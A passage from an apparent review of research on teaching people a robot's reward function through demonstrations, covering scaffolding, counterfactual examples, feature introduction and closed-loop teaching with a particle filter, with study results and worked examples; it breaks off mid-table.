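The stronger model combines reward inference with memory. Many people classify new things by comparing them with examples they remember, and the coverage results suggest that participants did this with the car. In the hybrid model, the viewer's expectation that the car will take trajectory ξ in a new scene is

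P(ξ | examples) ∝ min(inference, memory)

The inference term is how likely ξ is under the weights the viewer currently believes in. The memory term is higher when the viewer has seen the car do something similar in a scene of the same type. Because the model takes the smaller of the two, a viewer expects the car to speed up ahead of a tailgater only if this fits the reward they have inferred and they have seen it speed up before.

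Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings from the earlier studies, averaged within each group. The inference models alone correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, and memory alone at 0.40. The hybrids ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which inference model they included. Even the best hybrid accounts for little more than a third of the variation in average ratings. The same data had inspired the hybrid, so a fair test would be to use it to choose new examples and show them to new people.

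### Imitating actions or inferring rewards

In some cases, a viewer might predict a robot's next action purely from memory of what it did in similar situations, without thinking about its reward. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared this kind of *imitation learning* with IRL in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*.

Lage and colleagues used an imitation learner that connects situations in a network, with stronger connections between more similar ones. It predicts actions in new situations by spreading the demonstrated actions along these connections. An algorithm chooses the teaching examples by repeatedly adding the situation that would leave the learner with the fewest wrong predictions. For the learner that infers rewards, they used maximum entropy IRL and chose the examples with a version of SCOT.

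The researchers tested people in two domains. One was a 9×9 grid of coloured squares where colour determined the reward. The other was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which an agent reads six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers so that medical knowledge would not help. They assigned each of 147 people to one domain and one type of summary, then asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new situations.

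The table gives the share of correct predictions on those nine situations, for software learners and for people.

| Learner | Examples chosen for | HIV treatment | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, imitation | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Software, imitation | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Software, reward inference | Reward inference | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Software, reward inference | Imitation | 0.33 | 0.22 |
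| People | Imitation | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| People | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With the wrong examples, the software learners were close to guessing. These figures exaggerate the usual effect, because Lage and colleagues deliberately picked summaries and test situations that showed a clear difference. Across all the HIV situations not in those summaries, an imitation learner's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.76 with examples chosen for reward inference. In the grid, the equivalent drop was from 0.63 to 0.24.

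People in the HIV task mostly imitated. When asked how they made their predictions, 78% described something like finding the most similar chart in the summary, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was meant to achieve. Participants did significantly better with examples chosen for imitation than with examples that assumed the wrong model of their reasoning, answering 45% of questions correctly rather than 33%.

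In the grid, 27% of participants described inferring a reward, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring a reward got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. The first group may have been more attentive, but reward inference is also the better method in a domain where reward depends only on colour. The two types of summary worked equally well, and even the people who described inferring a reward did no better with examples chosen for reward inference.

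One reason may be that participants considered features that neither model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colours. In the HIV task, some matched the overall shape of the bar charts. A teacher who correctly assumes that people infer a reward, but is wrong about which features they consider, may still choose unhelpful examples.

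Lage and colleagues had expected less reward inference in the HIV task because it is harder to understand how treatments change the patient. They also suggest that familiarity matters, since most people understand a map better than a set of biomarkers. The study cannot separate these explanations because the two domains differed in both respects, as well as in how the examples looked on screen.

Instructions probably matter too, as they may have in Lee and colleagues' studies. Telling people that there is a reward may help them infer it.

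### What a different reward would have done

Huang's and Lage's models differ in many ways, but in both, the viewer's lessons show one agent, with one reward function, in a series of different situations. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* that such lessons leave out a step that should come first.

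Their argument comes from the Variation Theory of Learning, which researchers have applied to teaching vocabulary, mathematics and chemistry. According to this theory, people notice an aspect of something only after they have seen it vary. The theory prescribes four steps. For a car's driving style, they might look like this:

| Step | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The car makes the same merge several times |
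| Contrast | Only the driving style | A bold car and a cautious car face the same merge |
| Generalisation | Only the scene | The bold car merges, follows another car and meets a tailgater |
| Fusion | Everything | Different cars drive in different scenes |

Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 works on how people teach robots and learn about them, and found none that followed this sequence. They classified the lessons in both Huang's and Lage's studies as generalisation. Huang's participants saw several ways of driving through the same scene only in the test, when they had to choose among four trajectories.

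An exact viewer would not need contrast, because such a viewer can already work out how a more cautious car would have merged. Real viewers may not be able to, and then they learn little about the car's priorities from seeing it merge in front, because they don't know whether a cautious car would have done the same. Watching a cautious car brake and merge behind in the same scene would give them the comparison that the Bayesian models assume they make in their heads.

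Booth and colleagues also draw on Analogical Transfer Theory, which concerns how people use a familiar case to understand a new one. Experiments on analogical transfer found that people learn more from seeing two cases side by side than from seeing them separately, and that they are bad at recalling a relevant case unprompted. For the two merges, this would mean starting both cars from the same position and showing their trajectories together, so that the only visible differences come from the reward.

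The evidence for these theories comes mostly from classrooms and psychology laboratories, and Booth and colleagues did not run an experiment with robots. None of the 35 works used the sequence, but that shows only that researchers haven't tried it, not that it would help. The theory also leaves the designer to decide which aspects to vary and by how much. Booth and colleagues cite a study by Sequeira and Gervasio in which too much variation confused people about an agent's abilities and too little led people to overestimate or underestimate them. Too little variation also misled Huang's participants, who had only seen a car merge in front and assumed that it always would.

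Testing contrast in Huang's driving task would be fairly easy. One group could see six scenes with the real car, and another could see three scenes with both the real car and a more cautious one. The second group would need clear labels, since anyone who mistook the cautious car's merge for the real car's would learn the wrong reward.

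## Ordering and simplifying demonstrations

Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) leaves out any easy example that a harder one implies. In 2021, Lee and colleagues suspected that people need the easy examples too. They proposed that a demonstration with a small behaviour equivalence class (BEC) gives a viewer more information but takes more effort to understand. So they ended the lesson with SCOT's demonstrations, after easier ones, and tried to pick maps that people could read quickly.

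### Ideas from teaching and psychology

The order of the lesson is based on *scaffolding*, a term Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) used for the help a tutor gives someone with a task they cannot yet manage alone, such as giving them fewer things to deal with at once or doing part of the task for them. Reiser (2004) recommended that teaching software add structure to make a problem less complex. Lee and colleagues add structure by ordering the demonstrations from least to most informative.

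*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) connects scaffolding with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks a student can do with the right help but not alone. Lee's example is the language app Duolingo, which puts a question in this zone if the user has an 81% chance of answering it correctly.

Lee and colleagues draw on research about explanations to choose their maps. Lombrozo (2016) reports that people prefer simple explanations with few causes. If the robot takes a detour on a map with five patches of mud, and only one is near its route, a viewer may think that one of the other four caused the detour, so Lee and colleagues prefer maps without unnecessary mud. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2010) found that explaining can impair learning when it leads people to a false pattern. Lee and colleagues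 therefore change as little as possible from one map to the next, to try to make the true pattern easy to discover. If the robot goes straight on one map and takes a detour on the next, and the only difference is a new patch of mud, the viewer can see that the mud caused the detour.

A tutor also has to find out what a learner can already do, as Collins, Brown and Newman (1988) emphasise. To do this, Lee and colleagues needed test questions of known difficulty, which they derived from the same measure they used to order the lesson.

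### Building a lesson

Suppose there is room for five demonstrations and SCOT needs two of them. The algorithm fills the other three places as follows:

1. Run SCOT and put its demonstrations at the start of a list.
2. Sort all the remaining demonstrations by BEC area and divide them into six clusters, twice the number of empty places, so that each cluster contains demonstrations with similar areas.
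3. Draw a random sample of candidates from every other cluster. Skipping clusters prevents two neighbours in the lesson from having nearly the same area.
4. Starting with the most informative sample, find the candidates whose maps look most like the last map on the list. Add the one with the least clutter.
5. When the list is full, reverse it, so that the lesson starts with the easiest demonstration and ends with SCOT's.

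To compare two maps, the algorithm turns each into a string of ones and zeros that records what is at each location, then counts the changes needed to turn one string into the other. Maps that differ by one patch of mud are one change apart. The researchers choose what to count as clutter in each domain, such as the number of mud patches.

The algorithm prioritizes similarity over simplicity. Because SCOT ignores how its maps look, it may pick a cluttered one, and the algorithm will then tend to pick other cluttered maps to match. As a possible remedy, Lee and colleagues mention comparing all the sets of demonstrations that would satisfy SCOT and choosing one that also looks simple.

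The algorithm keeps SCOT's demonstrations for the end because sorting everything by area could place some of them too early. A SCOT demonstration can have a large area, since it may contribute only one of the constraints that the lesson needs. For example, an eight-action detour around three patches rules out few more values of m, the weight on mud, than a two-action detour around one. But if the three-patch detour came first, a perfect learner would learn nothing new from the one-patch detour.

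### Informative examples make hard questions

The same BEC area can predict how hard a demonstration would be as a test question in which the learner has to supply the robot's route. If the area is large, many different weights lead to the right route, so even someone with a vague or mistaken idea of the reward will often answer correctly. Learners need nearly the right weights to answer correctly when the area is small.

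The table is a worked example, not data from a study. It assumes that a person plans perfectly, knows that an action is worth −1, and thinks that all values of m between −6 and 0 are equally likely.

| Test map | Robot's route | Values of m that predict it | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch with a two-action detour | Round the patch | −6 to −2 | 67% |
| The same, then one patch with a four-action detour | Round the first patch, through the second | −4 to −2 | 33% |
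| Three patches with an eight-action detour, then three with a ten-action detour | Round the first group, through the second | −3.33 to −2.67 | 11% |

The last map would be the most informative demonstration, and it is the hardest question. But the measure doesn't account for what a particular person believes. Someone convinced that mud is worth −1 would get even the easiest question wrong, and Lee and colleagues later adjusted the measure for this.

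### The two studies

Lee and colleagues tested these ideas on 162 people recruited online, who each learned about agents in three small grid worlds. In the delivery domain, the agent earned 26 for delivering a package, but lost 3 for entering mud and 1 for each action. In the two-goal domain, it could reach either of two goals with different rewards. In the skateboard domain, it earned a reward for reaching a goal, and the penalty for each action was smaller once it had picked up a skateboard. The agent could also leave any map immediately if the penalties for completing the task would outweigh the reward. The maps showed mud and skateboards as plain shapes and colours so that participants couldn't guess the rewards from everyday knowledge.

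After each lesson, participants drew the route they thought was best on six new maps, two at each of three levels of difficulty. The main measure was how often these routes were optimal. Participants also rated their confidence, how informative the demonstrations were, how much effort they took and how puzzling they were.

One study, with 54 people, compared demonstrations that contained different amounts of information. Participants saw either SCOT's demonstrations or the same number with medium or low information, which meant three in the two-goal domain and two in each of the others. The other study, with 108 people, used five demonstrations per domain and compared three kinds of lesson:

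- *forward scaffolding*, from easy to hard
- *backward scaffolding*, the same demonstrations from hard to easy
- *no scaffolding*, with only highly informative demonstrations

Half the people in each group saw maps chosen to be simple and similar to each other. The other half saw maps chosen to be as cluttered and different as possible.

### Difficulty and information

BEC area predicted test difficulty well. Across both studies, participants found the optimal route on 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests (correlation −0.40).

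These results come from tests that the researchers had filtered by hand, and Lee's thesis describes a kind of demonstration for which BEC area fails as a measure. When the agent leaves a map at once, the constraints often rule out only half of the possible weights, so by BEC area this should be one of the easiest behaviors to predict, but people in pilot tests found it quite hard. Lee thinks they looked for the best way to complete the task without considering whether it was worth completing, which they could only judge by finding the best route and then comparing it with leaving. He removed the option to leave from his later studies.

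The results on teaching were less clear. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations found the optimal route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for medium information and 67% for low information. These differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and with 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Participants rated demonstrations that contained more information as less informative (correlation −0.28, p = 0.04). Their ratings of effort and puzzlement were not significantly related to information, so there is little direct evidence for the premise that informative demonstrations take more effort to understand.

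Some people can make good use of difficult demonstrations. One participant in the 108-person study wrote out five inequalities for the delivery domain, assumed that an action was worth −1, and concluded that mud was worth −3, which was exactly right, and a delivery 20, which was close. Most participants who commented were much vaguer, for example about whether yellow squares (the disguised mud) were bad and by how much.

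### Similar and uncluttered maps

Showing people similar, uncluttered maps made no detectable difference on easy and medium tests. On hard tests, people who had seen these maps found the optimal route 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen dissimilar, cluttered ones (p < 0.001). Lee and colleagues suggest that the easier demonstrations were already clear enough, while the informative ones, which people needed to understand for the hard tests, benefited from tidier maps.

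This result is useful but limited. The comparison group saw deliberately bad maps instead of ordinary ones, so some of the 14-point gap may come from the bad maps hurting that group's performance. The study also changed similarity and clutter together, so it cannot separate their effects.

In his thesis, Lee analysed the domains separately and found a significant effect only in the skateboard domain, where participants scored 62% on hard tests with good visuals and 33% with bad ones. The overall averages imply a gap of only about 7 points in the other two domains, in the same direction. Lee generally finds that demonstrations help more in complicated domains, and he considers the skateboard domain complicated because people have to compare whole routes. But participants with good visuals did much better on the hard skateboard tests than on the other hard tests, where the averages imply a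 score of about 37%. So the hard tests in the other domains may simply have been too hard for either kind of lesson to help much.

Oddly, people who saw the good visuals rated the demonstrations as more puzzling and more effortful. Their comments suggest this was partly because some of them mistook two nearly identical maps, shown in a row, for the same map, and thought the agent had behaved differently on it. Participants also couldn't go back to earlier demonstrations, because the researchers wanted to control the order. A small difference between maps helps only if the viewer notices it, so Lee and colleagues suggest showing such maps side by side and outlining the patch of mud that changed the agent's behaviour. In later studies they let people watch earlier demonstrations again.

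### Why scaffolding had so little effect

Forward and backward scaffolding led to almost identical results. Both groups found the optimal route on 89% of easy tests and 69% of medium tests. People without scaffolding did slightly worse on these, at 85% and 62%, but better on hard tests, at 46% compared with 34% for forward scaffolding (p = 0.05). The forward scaffolding and no-scaffolding groups both averaged 64% over the three levels, so scaffolding had no overall effect (p = 0.98). As with visuals, the difference on hard tests was significant only in the skateboard domain.

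The advantage on hard tests is weak evidence about the effect of order, because the group without scaffolding also saw different demonstrations. Theirs were all highly informative and therefore resembled the hard tests. Lee and colleagues suspect that some people matched the tests to remembered routes. Practice on hard cases can also improve performance on them for other reasons. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people who trained on visual patterns that were hard to tell apart improved more on a hard test than people who trained on easy ones.

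Only the comparison between forward and backward scaffolding isolates the effect of order, and the backward lessons may not have fully reversed the forward ones. According to the 2021 paper, every lesson in this study ended with SCOT's demonstrations. If that includes the backward lessons, the two orders differed only in the first two or three demonstrations. Lee's thesis, however, describes the backward lessons as the forward ones in reverse.

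Lee and colleagues mainly blame their measure of difficulty. It considers only one-step departures from the robot's route, which may not be the alternatives a person has in mind. It also ignores what the viewer already knows, so it would rate a demonstration as equally informative on a second viewing. If the "easy" demonstrations weren't reliably easier for people, neither lesson got much harder or easier as it went on, and reversing the order would have changed little.

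The success of BEC area on the tests is some evidence against this explanation. It separates questions people answer correctly 89% of the time from questions they answer correctly 36% of the time, so it must capture something about difficulty. But predicting a route is a different task from understanding one already on the screen. A viewer may easily understand a detour they would never have predicted.

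Scaffolding may also have had too little to simplify. Each domain had three reward features, which participants knew from the tutorials, and the teaching algorithm assumed that they also knew the penalty for taking an action, which left two weights to learn. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* describes a finding by Pashler and Mozer that moving from easy to hard examples helped people learn visual categories, but not when they were told beforehand which aspect of the images mattered. Scaffolding might similarly help people who have to discover that mud affects a robot's reward, but do little for people who already know.

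Lee and colleagues saw the opposite problem in their lessons, which often gave information about several weights at once. They suggested teaching one weight at a time, but when they later introduced features gradually, it had no detectable effect either.

It is also possible that the order of demonstrations matters very little in a lesson this short, since someone who remembers all five can think back over them in any order. Even in longer training, people can learn from a sequence that starts with the hard cases. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, trainees became reliably better at diagnosing melanoma whether they saw images of skin lesions from easy to hard or from hard to easy, although the title indicates some advantage for starting with the easy ones.

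Comparing the two studies gives a stronger reason to doubt that these lessons left much room for improvement. Both drew on the same pool of tests, yet people who saw two or three low-information demonstrations scored 67%, while people who saw five with forward scaffolding scored 64%. Neither study included a group that saw no demonstrations. Many people might have passed the easy tests by taking a short route and avoiding anything the tutorial had described as affecting the score, so it is hard to say how much any of the lessons taught them.

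The test results could help separate these explanations. Researchers could record how often people fail to predict each demonstration, order a new lesson by those failure rates instead of by BEC area, and compare it with the same lesson in reverse order. If the order still made no difference, the choice of measure would be a less likely explanation. Repeating the comparison without naming the features beforehand would show whether scaffolding helps people work out which features the robot's reward function depends on.

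## Demonstrations that contradict the learner's expectations

The scaffolded lessons of 2021 gave each demonstration a fixed score for informativeness, whatever the viewer had already seen. In 2022, Lee and colleagues replaced this score with one that depends on what the viewer expects. A viewer who expects the robot to go round the mud learns little from watching it do so, but has to change their mind about how bad mud is if the robot drives straight through.

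Lee and colleagues took the idea from research on how people explain things to each other. In a 2019 review, Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative, and that an explanation works only if the explainer and the listener have the same alternative in mind. Reiser, whose advice on simplifying problems had shaped the earlier lessons, also recommended sometimes giving learners an example that contradicts what they think. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI advice by contrasting the AI's answer with the one a person is likely to give.

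### Alternatives that nobody would think of

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) compares a demonstration with one-step departures from it, which people are unlikely to imagine.

Suppose the delivery robot drives through one patch of mud because going around would add six actions. A viewer who has only seen it make a short detour might think that m, the weight on mud, is −8 and expect the robot to go around. When it drives through, the viewer can conclude that m is at least −6.

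Standard IRL does not make this comparison. It moves the robot one step off its route, then has it continue under its true weights, with mud at −3. From there, finishing the detour would lose 5 (five extra actions), while going back and crossing the mud would lose 4 (one extra action and the mud), so the robot goes back. The resulting route wastes two actions and still crosses the mud. Comparing the demonstration with this route shows only that actions are bad, so standard IRL would infer no limit from the demonstration on how bad mud is.

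Lee and colleagues give an example in which one of the IRL alternatives avoids mud at first and drives through it later, which no reward function would lead a robot to do. A person would more naturally imagine a robot that dislikes mud more and avoids it the whole way.

Standard IRL can also overestimate what people learn. If the robot drives past a charging station when stopping would add four actions to its route, IRL infers that recharging is worth at most 4. But a viewer who already thought recharging was worth 1 would have expected this and may learn nothing from it. A viewer who was thinking only about mud may not have considered the station at all, because people tend to consider a few alternatives, whereas IRL checks every action at every step.

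Changing several actions at once would not be practical. The delivery robot has six possible actions, so there are 216 possible three-action sequences from any point on the route. *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) adds that many of the resulting constraints would be looser than those from changing one action, and therefore redundant.

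### Choosing the next demonstration

The new algorithm gets its alternatives from beliefs that the viewer might hold:

1. Start with the region of weights that the viewer may believe in. This can be every possible set of weights, or only those that fit what the viewer already knows, such as that actions are bad.
2. Sample several sets of weights from the region, spread out as evenly as possible.
3. For every demonstration the robot could give, plan the route it would take on that map under each sampled set. These are the routes a viewer might expect.
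4. Compare the expected routes with the robot's actual route, and turn each difference into a constraint.
5. Show the demonstration whose constraints shrink the region most.
6. Update the region and return to step 2, until no demonstration would shrink it further.

If μ lists the feature counts of the robot's route, and μ_b those of the route expected under belief b, the constraint is

w · (μ − μ_b) ≥ 0

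This is the same kind of half-space as before, but the alternative comes from a different source. If several routes are equally good under a belief, the algorithm assumes that the viewer expects the one with the highest true reward.

The next table is a worked example, not data from the study. The viewer knows that each action is worth −1. They have seen the robot make a two-action detour round one patch of mud, and they think m is between −6 and −2. The algorithm has sampled −2.5, −3.5 and −5 as possible beliefs about m.

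| Possible demonstration | Robot's route | Beliefs that predict the other route | Range left for m | Range shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, two-action detour | Round | None | −6 to −2 | 1 |
| One patch, four-action detour | Through | −5 | −4 to −2 | 2 |
| Three patches, eight-action detour | Round | −2.5 | −6 to −2.67 | 1.2 |
| Three patches, ten-action detour | Through | −3.5 and −5 | −3.33 to −2 | 3 |

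The algorithm would choose the ten-action example, then the eight-action one, which would halve the remaining range. It would never show the robot refusing a four-action detour, although that example is the easiest of the new ones to follow, because a learner with any belief still in the range would already predict it. Lee and colleagues call the method *counterfactual scaffolding*. It takes the largest step available each time, so the largest steps tend to come early, unlike ordinary scaffolding, which moves from easy to hard.

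The example also shows a weakness in the algorithm, which assumes that every viewer learns all the constraints, including those that follow only from beliefs they don't hold. A viewer who believed that m was −2.5 would have expected the robot to drive through the three patches, and would learn nothing from watching it do so. Lee and colleagues criticised standard IRL for considering too many alternatives, but their own method can also consider too many, though its alternatives are more plausible.

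The workshop paper measures a demonstration's value by how much area it removes from the region, while the later version divides the area before by the area after. Lee explains in his thesis that a region can be long and narrow when the viewer is unsure about only one weight. Shortening it then removes little area, even though the viewer has learned a lot. Switching to a ratio cannot affect which demonstration ranks highest at a given step, because all the candidates start from the same region, but it matters when researchers compare gains at different steps.

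Huang and colleagues also modeled the viewer's beliefs, but they used the same 1,000 sets of weights throughout a lesson. Drawing a new sample after each demonstration lets the algorithm examine the weights that are still possible in finer detail. The method suits small worlds because it takes a lot of computation. With the 25,600 demonstrations of the earlier delivery domain and 25 sampled beliefs, the algorithm would have to compare 640,000 expected routes with the robot's own at the first step.

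### Introducing features gradually

To avoid teaching several weights at once, Lee and colleagues added *feature scaffolding*, which hides a feature by leaving out every demonstration that would reveal anything about its weight. At least two features remain, because behaviour reveals only how weights compare. In the delivery domain, the lesson first compares mud with actions, then recharging with actions, and finally all three. Within each stage, the algorithm chooses demonstrations based on what the viewer expects, and it stops when no remaining demonstration would teach the viewer anything new.

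The algorithm starts by hiding the feature that appears in the fewest of the possible constraints. Actions appear in many constraints, so they are a convenient unit for measuring the other features.

Lee's general version goes through every combination of two or more features. There are 4 such combinations for three features but 1,013 for ten, so the method becomes impractical for the complicated rewards for which it might be most useful. He leaves a more efficient version for future work.

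### Difficulty for a particular viewer

Under the new measure of difficulty, a test is harder when a smaller share of the region of weights the viewer may believe in would lead them to the correct route.

For example, the hardest map in the previous section's table required m to be between −3.33 and −2.67. For a beginner who considers every value from −6 to 0, 11% of the range gives the right answer. For someone who has narrowed it to between −4 and −2, a third does. For someone convinced that mud is worth no less than −2, none does. The old measure would rate the map as equally hard for all three. (The comparison between people works only if researchers measure the overlap as a share of each person's range. The beginner's overlap and the better-informed viewer's are equally long.)

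### The study

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and analysed the results of 212, after excluding four whose test performance was unusually poor. Participants learned about a robot in three grid worlds. The first was the delivery domain, with the same three weights as the toy example. In the second, the robot lost different amounts of reward for crossing two kinds of tile. In the third, it lost less reward per action when riding a skateboard or following a marked path.

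The researchers divided participants into four groups. Two saw demonstrations chosen based on the viewer's expectations, and two saw ones chosen by the baseline, the 2021 method. In each pair, one group's lessons introduced features gradually. Everyone saw five demonstrations in the delivery and tile domains and seven in the skateboard domain, on maps chosen to be similar and uncluttered. In theory, all the lessons narrowed the possible weights to an equally small region. Participants then drew the robot's route on two easy, two medium and two hard maps per domain.

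Participants found the optimal route on 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and were less confident on harder tests (correlation −0.36). These results confirm that the new measure predicts difficulty, but not that taking beliefs into account improved the prediction, since the old measure had separated tests about as well in 2021. To sort the tests, the researchers assumed that every participant had learned only whether each feature was good or bad, so the measure wasn't tailored to individuals.

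Choosing demonstrations that contradict the learner's expectations did not significantly change overall test performance (p = 0.49). On hard tests, the two groups that saw these demonstrations scored 44%, compared with 37% for the baseline groups (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they scored lower than the baseline groups, 83% compared with 90% (p = 0.002). They also rated their lessons as requiring more mental effort (p = 0.03), watched each demonstration slightly more often, and spent about 18% longer on each test. They did not rate the demonstrations as significantly more informative.

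Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on test scores, perceived effort or perceived informativeness. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features were too few for it to help. The tutorials had also told participants what the features were, so participants knew that recharging mattered even if a lesson's demonstrations involved only mud and actions.

### Where the reversal came from

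The scores for the four separate groups change the picture.

| Demonstrations chosen by | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests | Median effort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |
| Baseline method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| Viewer's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| Viewer's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |

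The loss on easy tests comes entirely from the group in the third row, which scored significantly lower than each of the others. The group in the last row found its lessons the most effortful, but it scored highest on hard tests and did no worse on easy ones. So demonstrations that contradict expectations don't necessarily make people worse at easy cases, though they may when they involve several features at once.

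This also casts doubt on the finding that gradual introduction makes no difference. On easy tests, it was associated with a score 3 points lower with the baseline method but 16 points higher with expectation-based demonstrations. Combining the two comparisons hides most of the 16-point difference. That difference may not be due to feature scaffolding, however, because the researchers also adjusted the third group's lessons. The algorithm would otherwise have needed fewer demonstrations for this group than for the others. To keep the numbers equal, the researchers chose demonstrations that gave 70% of the largest possible gain in the delivery and skateboard domains.

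Lee's thesis reports results by domain, and the reversal is significant only in the skateboard domain. There, people scored 49% on hard tests and 59% on easy ones after expectation-based demonstrations, compared with 27% and 77% for the baseline. The overall averages imply that in the other two domains, people scored about 42% on hard tests and at least 95% on easy ones with either method. With easy scores that high, a better lesson could hardly raise them. The skateboard domain is also the one where people have to compare whole routes, so a few confusing examples may do more harm there.

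Lee and colleagues wonder whether the extra effort is connected with the better performance on hard tests. The results by domain give little support for this, because effort differed significantly only in the tile domain and scores only in the skateboard domain.

### Too surprising, or forgotten

Lee and colleagues think the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suggest in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that the lessons moved too quickly past the early ideas, so they had each new demonstration add only one constraint.

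This is plausible, since the algorithm takes the largest step it can. But because of the 70% rule, the group that scored poorly on the easy tests saw smaller steps than the algorithm would have chosen, at least in two domains, including the one where the reversal appeared. If surprise was the problem, the size of the region that a demonstration eliminates may be a poor measure of surprise, because a modest reduction that depends on three weights may be harder to understand than a large one that depends on two.

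Lee's thesis offers another explanation. The demonstrations needed for the easy tests came early in the lesson, and those for the hard tests came late. Participants may have remembered the later ones better and copied them instead of working out a reward. Similarly, people in the 2021 study who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better on hard tests and slightly worse on easy ones. This explanation is less likely because participants in the 2022 study could go back to earlier demonstrations before the tests began, and because the group in the last row did well on both easy and hard tests.

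Many of the demonstrations may also not have contradicted what participants expected. The researchers planned the lessons in advance for an imagined viewer who at first knew only that actions are bad and then learned everything each demonstration could teach. A participant who missed the point of the first detour might have had no particular expectation about the second demonstration. The study recorded participants' predictions only after the lesson, so it did not measure how surprised they were during it.

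A better test would ask participants to draw the route they expect the robot to take before each demonstration. Researchers could then vary the size of each step in the lesson separately from the number of features it involves, while keeping the final demonstrations the same. They would also need to give an easy test right after the demonstrations that cover its material, and a similar one at the end. If people failed the first test after wrongly predicting those demonstrations, the lesson was probably too surprising. If they passed the first but failed the second, they had understood the early examples and then forgotten them or lost track of how they fit with later ones. Every group would need the same prediction questions, because answering them may help people learn. A domain with six or more features, some of which the researchers did not name beforehand, would be a fairer test of whether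 gradual introduction helps.

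## Tests, feedback and correction during teaching

The 2022 lessons were prepared in full before the participant arrived, so anyone who missed the point of an early detour had to follow the rest of the lesson without understanding it. A human tutor would ask a question to check. In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues put tests into the lesson and used the answers to choose what came next. They call this *closed-loop* teaching, as opposed to an *open-loop* lesson, which runs to the end regardless of what the learner has understood.

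They had another reason to include tests. According to research on the *testing effect*, people learn more when they spend part of their study time answering questions. A test can therefore help the learner even if the teacher ignores the answer.

### How a lesson works

Each lesson teaches a few related constraints on the weights, such as "mud is at least twice as bad as an action". The algorithm decides on the constraints and their order in advance, using the expectation-based selection and gradual introduction of features from 2022. If m is the weight on mud and an action is worth −1, the delivery robot's first lesson might teach that m ≤ −2 and m ≥ −4. It would go like this:

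1. *Demonstrations.* The robot makes a two-action detour round a patch of mud, then drives through a patch where the detour would take four actions. Wherever possible, each demonstration adds only one constraint.
2. *Diagnostic tests.* The person draws the robot's route on new maps. These look unlike the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, so a remembered route is of little use.
3. *Feedback.* The person finds out immediately whether the route was right and, if it wasn't, how it differed from the robot's.
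4. *Remedial demonstration.* After a wrong answer, the robot demonstrates the constraint that the person missed, on a map with as little clutter as possible.
5. *Remedial tests.* The person tries another cluttered map. If they get it wrong, they receive feedback and a new test, with no more demonstrations, until they get one right.

Someone who passes the diagnostic tests goes straight to the next lesson.

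The algorithm finds the missed constraint by comparing the person's route with the robot's. If the person drives through one patch of mud and the robot takes two extra actions to go around it, the comparison gives the constraint m ≤ −2. The missed constraint may come from outside the current lesson. For example, if a person makes an unprofitable trip to a charging station during a lesson on mud, the trip shows a mistake about recharging, and the remedial demonstration will address recharging.

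The method treats every wrong route as a sign that the person has misunderstood the weights. This is a strong assumption, because a person may know the weight on mud but miscount the squares. They would then get a demonstration about mud that they didn't need, although the feedback might help them notice the miscount.

### Tracking beliefs with a particle filter

To choose a remedial demonstration, the algorithm needs an estimate of what the learner currently believes. The 2022 method's shrinking region of possible weights works only while the learner answers correctly. After the two-action detour, the region contains only values of m at or below −2. If the learner then drives through the mud on a similar map, that answer implies that m is at least −2. Only −2 satisfies both constraints, so almost nothing is left of the region and it no longer gives the algorithm a usable estimate of the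 learner's beliefs.

Lee and colleagues replaced the region with a *particle filter*. This is a large collection of guesses, or particles, each of which is one set of reward weights that the person might believe in. Every particle has a share of the total probability. When a demonstration or a test answer provides a new constraint, the filter multiplies each particle's share by

f(x) = 1 if u · x ≥ 0, and exp(κ u · x) if u · x < 0

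and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Here x is the particle's set of weights, scaled to length 1, and u is the direction that points straight into the half of the space that fits the constraint. All the beliefs in that half keep their shares relative to each other. In the other half, a belief loses more the further it lies from the boundary, at a rate set by κ. (The full formula also contains constants that make it a proper probability distribution.) The researchers set κ to 2, so a single constraint never multiplies a share by less than e⁻², or about 0.14.

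The table is a worked example, not data from the study. It uses only four possible values of m and sets the value of recharging to zero. The person sees a two-action detour around one patch of mud, then wrongly drives through the mud when tested on the same choice.

| Possible m | At the start | After the demonstration | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% | 8% |
| −1 | 25% | 20% | 26% |
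| −3 | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| −5 | 25% | 37% | 29% |

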